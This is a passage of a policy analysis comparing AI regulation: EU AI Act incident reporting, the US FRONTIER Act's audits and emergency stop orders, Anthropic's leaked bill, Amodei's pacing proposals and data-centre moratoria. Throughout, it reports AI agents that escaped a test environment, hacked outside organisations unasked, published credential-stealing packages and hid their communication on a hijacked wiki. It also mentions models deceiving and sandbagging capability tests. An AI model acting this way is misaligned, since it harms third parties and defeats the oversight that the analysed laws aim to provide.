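OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the hack. No American state law clearly required it to tell anyone. New York's law had not taken effect, and California officials said that the hack fell below their threshold for a report. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out another gap in California's law. The reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data do not show whether the prototype was one of them. California's governor has since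 issued an order asking officials to recommend a wider definition that would include incidents like this one.

The Act may not have required a report of the hack either, so the case doesn't clearly show that the European law worked and the American ones didn't. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch notes that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it for models. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the hack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

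In its guidelines, the Commission tries to fix the problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice does the same, and gives signatories five days to report such a breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither document binds a court. Herbosch finds the Commission's reading persuasive, because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed about dangerous models, but accepts that it goes beyond the definition's wording.

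OpenAI's later conduct suggests that companies are unsure or disagree about what they must report. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the company filed no formal report on this. It did report that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages, though that seems to have done no measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the wiki case, and a duty to report does little good when the company hasn't noticed the incident.

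### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Even if "serious incident" were clearly defined, it would be unclear whether the Act applies to an unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters of the Centre for European Policy concludes that the hack probably falls outside the reporting rules, since the prototype was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters considers this a structural gap because developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

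The opposing argument is that a company can put a model into service without selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, builds this case in three steps:

1. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
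2. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service.
3. So if a developer gives its own staff in Europe an internal assistant that runs on an unreleased model, the model is covered.

Another exemption, in Article 2(6), might still remove many internal models from the Act. It covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's law on chemicals, which regulates small experiments under controlled conditions less strictly than research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model that researchers train to study how deception arises would be exempt, but one that helps engineers build the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits the distinction is blurry, since basic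 research may contribute to next year's model, and some purely scientific projects are enormous.

This argument is stronger for models that employees already rely on than for models still being tested, because Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, is arguably exempt. To bring OpenAI's prototype within the Act under this argument, the Commission would probably have to show that staff were already using it for work other than testing, and that this use had some connection to the EU. The EU connection could be as hard to show as the use itself, since OpenAI does much of its research in the United States.

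Herbosch makes a simpler argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so a released model that played a part could trigger the duty to report. The report would then have to describe the prototype too, because the Act asks for "relevant information" and the prototype was the main attacker. Some legal scholars add that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the Act can't be enforced against it until launch.

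Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The phrase was probably meant for trials planned to take place in the real world. OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of the real world, even though the model broke into a real company.

Küsters has the stronger argument about the prototype alone, but Herbosch makes a good case that this incident was reportable because a commercial model was also involved. That is not very reassuring, because a developer that tested only internal prototypes could still argue that it owed the AI Office no report, even if one of them attacked a European hospital.

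The Commission may soon take a position. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Anthropic had disclosed that its models got into three outside organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test the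 exemption directly.

### What European technology rules have cost

The official cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. It expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together that is roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value. The supporting study, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, broke the rules into tasks and estimated the time and money each would take. This method estimates the cost of paperwork reasonably well, but omits the cost of products that companies delay or never build.

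Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It was written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the official study, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misapplied their numbers. Their highest estimate, an overhead of 17%, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already, and they expected such systems to be a small minority. Their objection is sound, and the €31 billion figure is probably much too high. But the official figures were probably too low, since the EU acknowledged in its amending regulation that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", though it gave no new estimate.

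None of these numbers covers frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. Economists looking for evidence of how a large European technology law affects a market have mostly studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how developers enter the market and what users want, they estimate that the law cut the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. The result depends heavily on timing because the GDPR applied to any app with European users, wherever its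 developer was based, which makes it hard to find a comparable group of unaffected apps.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) uses a better comparison group, comparing investment in European and American start-ups before and after the law took effect. Relative to American start-ups, European ones saw weekly deals fall by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fall by 39.6%. However, the data cover only the first few months under the GDPR, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would enforce it. An American investment boom during those months would also make the European figures look worse.

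These studies give serious reason to worry about the Act's rules on uses of AI. Like the GDPR, those rules will apply to many small companies, which have to spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over few customers. The studies are much less relevant to the systemic-risk duties, because a training run above 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, and a developer that can afford one can also afford a compliance team.

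The frontier duties could still impose costs indirectly. If a developer delays a model in Europe or keeps it out, European businesses that would have built on it lose out. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its complaint was mainly about privacy law. Legal uncertainty probably contributed to the GDPR's costs, and the dispute over internal testing is creating more uncertainty. A large fine for an American AI company could also provoke retaliation. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google under a different digital law in July 2026.

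### Safety, cost and precedent

The Act's safety benefit is probably larger than that of the American state laws, but it is largely unproven. As with the state laws, the duties may change little at the most careful companies, but the powers to enforce them matter more. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that did not satisfy the AI Office, it could demand better ones under threat of a fine. The White House could not have done this under the 2023 promises. If the replies show poor containment, the Commission can ask the company to improve it and, in a serious case, to withdraw the model.

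The hack is weak evidence about whether fines deter carelessness, because it happened before the Commission could impose any. The Commission has not yet fined a model developer. OpenAI tightened its controls on its own after the hack, and had strong commercial reasons to do so.

The social cost of the frontier duties is probably modest for the developers and uncertain for everyone else. The rules on high-risk uses are likely to cost much more in total. They may also prevent non-catastrophic harms, such as a biased system rejecting qualified job applicants, so they need a separate assessment.

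The Act breaks few norms in Europe, which has regulated product safety similarly for decades. The EU's elected Parliament and its member governments approved it, it applies to every developer above a stated threshold, and a company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. American officials object more to its reach, since decisions in Brussels can change how a company in San Francisco runs its laboratory. But governments commonly set conditions for products sold in their territory, as the Act does. Regulating a prototype that no European can buy would be more unusual.

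The main risk of setting a bad precedent comes from how the Commission fills gaps in the Act. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it also writes the guidelines on what they mean. Reading "serious incident" to include hacking is sensible safety policy, but a company could face a fine of hundreds of millions of euros over a duty that the Act does not clearly state. Officials who stretch one definition for a good reason may also later stretch another for a worse reason. Lawmakers could avoid this by amending the definition, and they had the chance when they revised the Act in July 2026.

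### Is the Act heavy-handed?

Critics have a reasonable case that the Act's rules on uses of AI are heavy-handed. The rules cover hiring, education, credit, policing and medicine, and a small company selling recruitment software will have to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. European lawmakers accepted part of the criticism when they postponed these rules by 16 months for some systems and a year for others.

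The charge is much weaker against the frontier chapter, which does not cap a developer's compute, require permission to train or release a model, or require a shutdown switch. According to CSIS, the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the AI Act. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is restrictive, but it is a reserve power that officials have not used.

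People who warn against "the EU approach" often treat its two parts as one, as do some who recommend it. A country could adopt the duties on a few dozen frontier models without the rules on recruitment software, in which case the evidence from small app developers would be a poor guide to the cost.

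## The FRONTIER Act: audits and emergency stop orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before finishing an investigation. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The bill would also require the larger frontier developers to undergo independent audits, which California and New York do not require.

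Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. They developed it as part of a wider package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. In a release from Trahan's office, one of the sponsors pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week.

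### Three tiers of developer

The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
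| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

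The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. California's test of $500 million in annual revenue could miss a company that spends billions on research before it earns much, but the bill would cover that company once its revenue reached $50 million over three years. A laboratory that sold nothing would still fall outside the two upper tiers, however much it spent.

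A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate smaller models itself.

The reporting duty is much broader than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, and any theft of its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack under this rule, if the prototype had used enough compute. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that a model that briefly left its test environment was never out of control.

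Fines are up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts separately, so a company that withheld a report for 100 days could owe $100 million. The government could also fine the smallest frontier developers, which neither state law allows.

### Private verifiers with a federal licence

Large developers would write their own safety frameworks, as they do in California, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. The annual audit would check whether a company has followed its framework, so a company could pass by following a mediocre one.

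Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The assessment covers both released models and those used only by the company's staff. The verifier can see unredacted records and question staff. It reports at least every six months and must send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to soften a bad report before officials read it. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

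If new evidence undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. If the verifier decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

A verifier can't block a release. The bill also sets no penalty for a developer that responds on time but rejects the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules may make some corrections mandatory. Even so, a company would take a considerable legal and political risk by ignoring a written warning that officials already had.

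Developers choose their own verifiers, which is an obvious weakness because a strict verifier may lose a valuable client, as a strict financial auditor may. The bill addresses this mainly by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to act, so it has a good reason to document the problems it finds.

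However, victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue a verifier, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some immunity may be necessary, since few firms would take on work that could bankrupt them after one disaster, but this rule leaves the threat of losing the licence as almost the only check on careless verification.

The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers have a year to hire a verifier, starting from the date the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. They could therefore go without a verifier for about 18 months after the bill became law, or longer if few organisations qualified.

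### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers assess whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Under the bill, private firms therefore weigh benefits against risks for each company's models, a kind of comparison that people usually make when debating whole policies.

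Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A verifier who multiplies the damage by its probability gets an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes easily. Even if an extra safeguard costing $1 million would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $5 billion in expected damage, the standard wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A rule requiring every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents would be much stricter here.

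The probabilities are also very uncertain. One competent verifier might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a thousand. If the possible harm includes human extinction, even a tiny probability might outweigh any benefit, so the verdict would depend on a single speculative number. The people at risk are also often not the people who benefit, since a developer's customers may gain most from a model and the victims of an attack may never have used it.

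Still, a good argument for the standard is that it would force verifiers to consider the harm caused by delay. But only catastrophic risks count against a model, so a verifier would have no reason to mark down a model that put a million people out of work.

### How an emergency order would work

The emergency power covers every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, and the test for using it is different. The Secretary must find that a model's development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary does not have to weigh the model's benefits.

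Suppose that the Secretary serves an order on 1 March.

1. This provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and it takes effect at once. The developer normally gets notice beforehand and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too close.
2. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary must then disclose the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and decide the case within 30 days.
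3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. It can end earlier if the developer requested a hearing promptly, because it lapses seven days after the hearing decision.
4. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on 14 April would end on 13 July.
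5. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can do so only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

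A company that violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violates one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Instead of shutting a model down completely, the Secretary could order a developer to bar one group of users, forbid one kind of use, or allow access only with a particular safeguard. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by releasing much the same model under a new name. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and works with the developer on the suspended activity, but not a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

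### Which limits prevent which abuses

Much of the emergency section consists of limits on the Secretary.

| Possible abuse | What limits it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model on a hunch | The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, and a final order needs a written finding | The Secretary runs the hearing or picks the officer who does |
| Making a temporary order permanent | Orders expire, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts | The bill sets no maximum number of renewals |
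| Changing the demands once the company has met them | Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met | The Secretary writes the conditions |
| Acting in secret | Congress gets a copy within three days and a report on the power's use every six months; the Secretary must publish final orders | The Secretary need not publish provisional orders |
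| Using another power to avoid these limits | The emergency section is the only federal route for restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | Officials could give a different reason |

The most serious gap is in judicial review. No judge may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose its most valuable product for 45 days before a judge looked at the facts. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, it seems no judge would ever look at them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes court review without mentioning this restriction on reviewing provisional orders.

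A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could do a lot of damage in 45 days, for example by acting just before the company sold shares to the public. It is also unclear whether the exception for constitutional claims would help a company that accused the Secretary of using a valid power to punish its speech.

The argument for excluding judges is that a judge might suspend an order by mistake and allow a catastrophe that could not be undone. That is a good reason for judges to be cautious, but a weak reason to exclude them. The government could still act almost as quickly if an order took effect immediately but lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within a week.

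The exclusivity clause may be the bill's most valuable protection for developers. It applies even to the president, and a developer could sue to stop any official who ignored it. Without such a clause, an administration can use powers that lack the bill's limits, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. If they restricted a model under export control law and cited foreign espionage, it probably wouldn't.

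### How imminent is "imminent"?

The trigger for a stop order, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is vaguer than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A Secretary might then be able to suspend almost any model that is very good at hacking. Judges might well read "imminent" in its ordinary sense, as harm about to happen, but they would not get to rule on a provisional order.

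Supporters can reply that a narrower trigger might be useless, because if the Secretary had to wait for proof that an attack was under way, the order could arrive after the damage. The list of harms also limits political misuse. A Secretary who disliked a chatbot's opinions would have to explain how they might contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and defend that explanation to Congress within days.

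American regulators already have similar powers over other dangerous products. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, but only after two of the planes had crashed. The Commerce Secretary could act on a prediction. Using the power to suspend a product before any accident, with the courts unable to intervene for weeks, is therefore more of a break with American practice than the power itself.

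### Federal override of state law

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would sacrifice state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

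The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and privacy laws, and decide how their own agencies use AI. According to Rep. Trahan's office, this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the broader override. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it.

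The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the override is meant to cover. The bill's wording is less clear, because a court might not regard a law already in force as imposing "new" obligations. If the override does cover existing laws, it may start too early, since it has no delayed start date and developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Capitol Releases quotes a supporter who wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, which would be an easy fix.

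On balance, the bill would probably protect the public from catastrophic risks better than current state laws do, because its duties are stricter. But states could no longer go further, as Illinois did on third-party evaluation. The bill also has no whistleblower protection like California's, and it is uncertain whether California's would remain in force.

State attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' reports and could sue developers that broke the rules, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. Because the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, federal enforcement could weaken if an administration lost interest in AI safety, but state officials could still enforce the law.

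### The burden on companies

The sponsors respond to complaints about cost by arguing that very few companies would pay it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, as saying that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. This argument is persuasive for the audits. If verification cost a company $100 million over three years, that would be only 1% of the $10 billion it must have spent on AI to enter the top tier.

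Emergency orders could cost far more. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months, even without a renewal, and the bill offers no compensation if the Secretary was wrong. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would suffer too, which is a strong argument for partial orders. Investors might also treat the power itself as a risk. The size of these costs depends mostly on how often Secretaries use the power, which nobody can know yet.

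### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block the model, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

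The choice between the two procedures depends partly on which mistake is worse. A mistaken Secretary can suspend a safe model for weeks under the FRONTIER Act, while a slow or unconvinced judge can leave a dangerous model running under Anthropic's bill. The delay may be short, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. But a judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence very quickly, and might reasonably hesitate to shut down a major product based on one government expert's opinion.

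Anthropic has an interest in early court review because it is one of the companies that would receive such orders, and its dispute with the Pentagon gives it good reason to want a judge involved. That interest doesn't weaken the argument for early review.

The proposal to leave evaluators unlicensed is harder to defend, because a developer could choose the most lenient evaluator and officials would have no licence to revoke. The best argument for leaving them unlicensed is that licensing lets officials exclude evaluators they dislike and may leave too few to do the work.

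### Amodei's proposals to slow development

In September, Anthropic's chief executive also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, a proposal that neither bill contains. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

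The essay set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked AI progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
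3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and outlined a possible law. It would combine risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He also noted that the White House Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation.

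Embedded evaluators might notice problems that a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would miss. A verifier has to know which records to request, while someone who works in the building may hear engineers worrying about a failed test. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But they may come to share the company's outlook, so the Act's independence rules and the threat of losing a licence would be useful for them too.

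Speed limits on AI progress would go much further than the bill. An emergency order applies to a particular model after officials see a danger, whereas a speed limit would slow every leading company before anyone had found a problem with its work. A speed limit would also require a way to measure progress. Training compute doesn't account for better algorithms, and developers could deliberately lower their models' scores on capability tests.

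Amodei supports slowing down because he believes an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and attack, so there is more to study. His argument is plausible, but the benefit depends on companies spending the time on safety and on methods improving quickly enough to matter.

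Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation for its own benefit. The second accusation has some merit here, because a limit on progress could protect today's leading companies from competitors trying to catch up, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. But Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before its rivals had to, and the limit would also restrict its own research.

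House Speaker Mike Johnson's reply that companies are free to slow down on their own is a good answer on embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted alone, but a poor one on pacing, because a company that slowed down alone could lose the lead to a less careful rival. The same problem arises between countries, so a limit that bound only American companies would be less effective the closer Chinese developers were behind them. People who want a complete halt object that pacing still allows companies to build systems they may be unable to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

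### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In early September, it showed no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the House sent it to two committees. One sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote that month, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, in response to the Hugging Face hack.

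That addition would fill a gap. The bill requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer protects weights from theft and responds to incidents, but doesn't explicitly require it to explain how the developer keeps a model inside a test environment. Safety advocates also want other changes, as the title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

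If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it won't end the patchwork of state rules. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

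## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building new data centers for training and running AI models until Congress passed a broad set of AI laws. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would suspend a single model. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the moratorium bill as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442, in June.

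### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* counts a site of any size as an AI data centre if somebody uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need, so the definition could include a supercomputer used only for climate modelling.

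From the day the bill became law, nobody could start building such a site, and unfinished projects would have to stop. The bill would also ban "upgrading" existing centres, but it doesn't define the term. Because it counts server racks as part of a data centre, putting newer chips in an existing centre might be illegal.

The Energy Secretary could inspect sites, demand documents and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each data centre's power and water use, noise, emissions and wages.

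The halt has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centres don't raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies
- affected communities can reject a data centre, and any that goes ahead creates union jobs

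One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

The approval condition alone would require a stricter system than the FRONTIER Act. It applies to AI products in general, with no compute threshold, so a start-up's homework app might need federal approval.

Congress can't bind its successors, so a later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of the bill's conditions. The repeal would have to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and 41 senators could block it with a filibuster. Deadlock in Congress, which now leaves companies free to build, would therefore keep the halt in place.

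### Aims and prospects

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an announcement from Sanders's Senate office, calls the bill a "reasonable pause" that would give democracy time to catch up with AI. The bill's aims include protecting workers, privacy, the environment and "the future of humanity". Its findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out.

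The findings also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as open to slowing down. Both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too, whereas the American halt would begin immediately. To counter foreign competition, the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify, since even the EU doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model.

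Neither version had moved beyond committee by late August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Support has grown since the summer, when House leaders weren't considering a halt (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). After the midterm elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026). On 17 November, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

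Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. President Trump seems unlikely to sign a new version, since his administration has promoted data centre construction.

### New York's pause

State and local officials have gone further than Congress. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoria by March 2026, according to Sanders's office. Inside Climate News reported in July that a Maryland county had adopted a two-year halt. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

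New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. In May, she had ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" and worried about seeming "inhospitable" to the industry (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). She later said the scale of 30 pending applications had helped change her mind. The table compares the order, as described in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), with the federal bill.

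| | Federal bill | New York's order |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | AI data centres of any size, plus other dense or liquid-cooled sites above 20 megawatts | Data centres of 50 megawatts or more |
| What stops | All building and upgrading, including work under way | Certain state environmental permits, unless the application was already complete |
| Exemptions | None | Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
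| When it ends | When Congress passes the required laws | When the state completes an environmental review |

Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Towns can still issue their own permits, so a project that needs no approval from the state's environmental department could go ahead.

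New York's legislature had already passed a separate bill on 4 June that would regulate data centres permanently. It would cover sites as small as 1 megawatt and set rules on renewable energy, labour standards and public hearings. Projects already under construction would be exempt. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had still not reached the governor on 2 December.

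### How a building halt could make AI safer

The safety argument for a national halt has four steps:

1. Developers run short of places to put new chips.
2. They train smaller models, run fewer experiments and operate fewer AI agents than they otherwise would have.
3. Dangerous abilities arrive later.
4. Researchers and lawmakers use the extra time to make AI safer.

Each step is plausible, but some of the benefit could be lost at every one.

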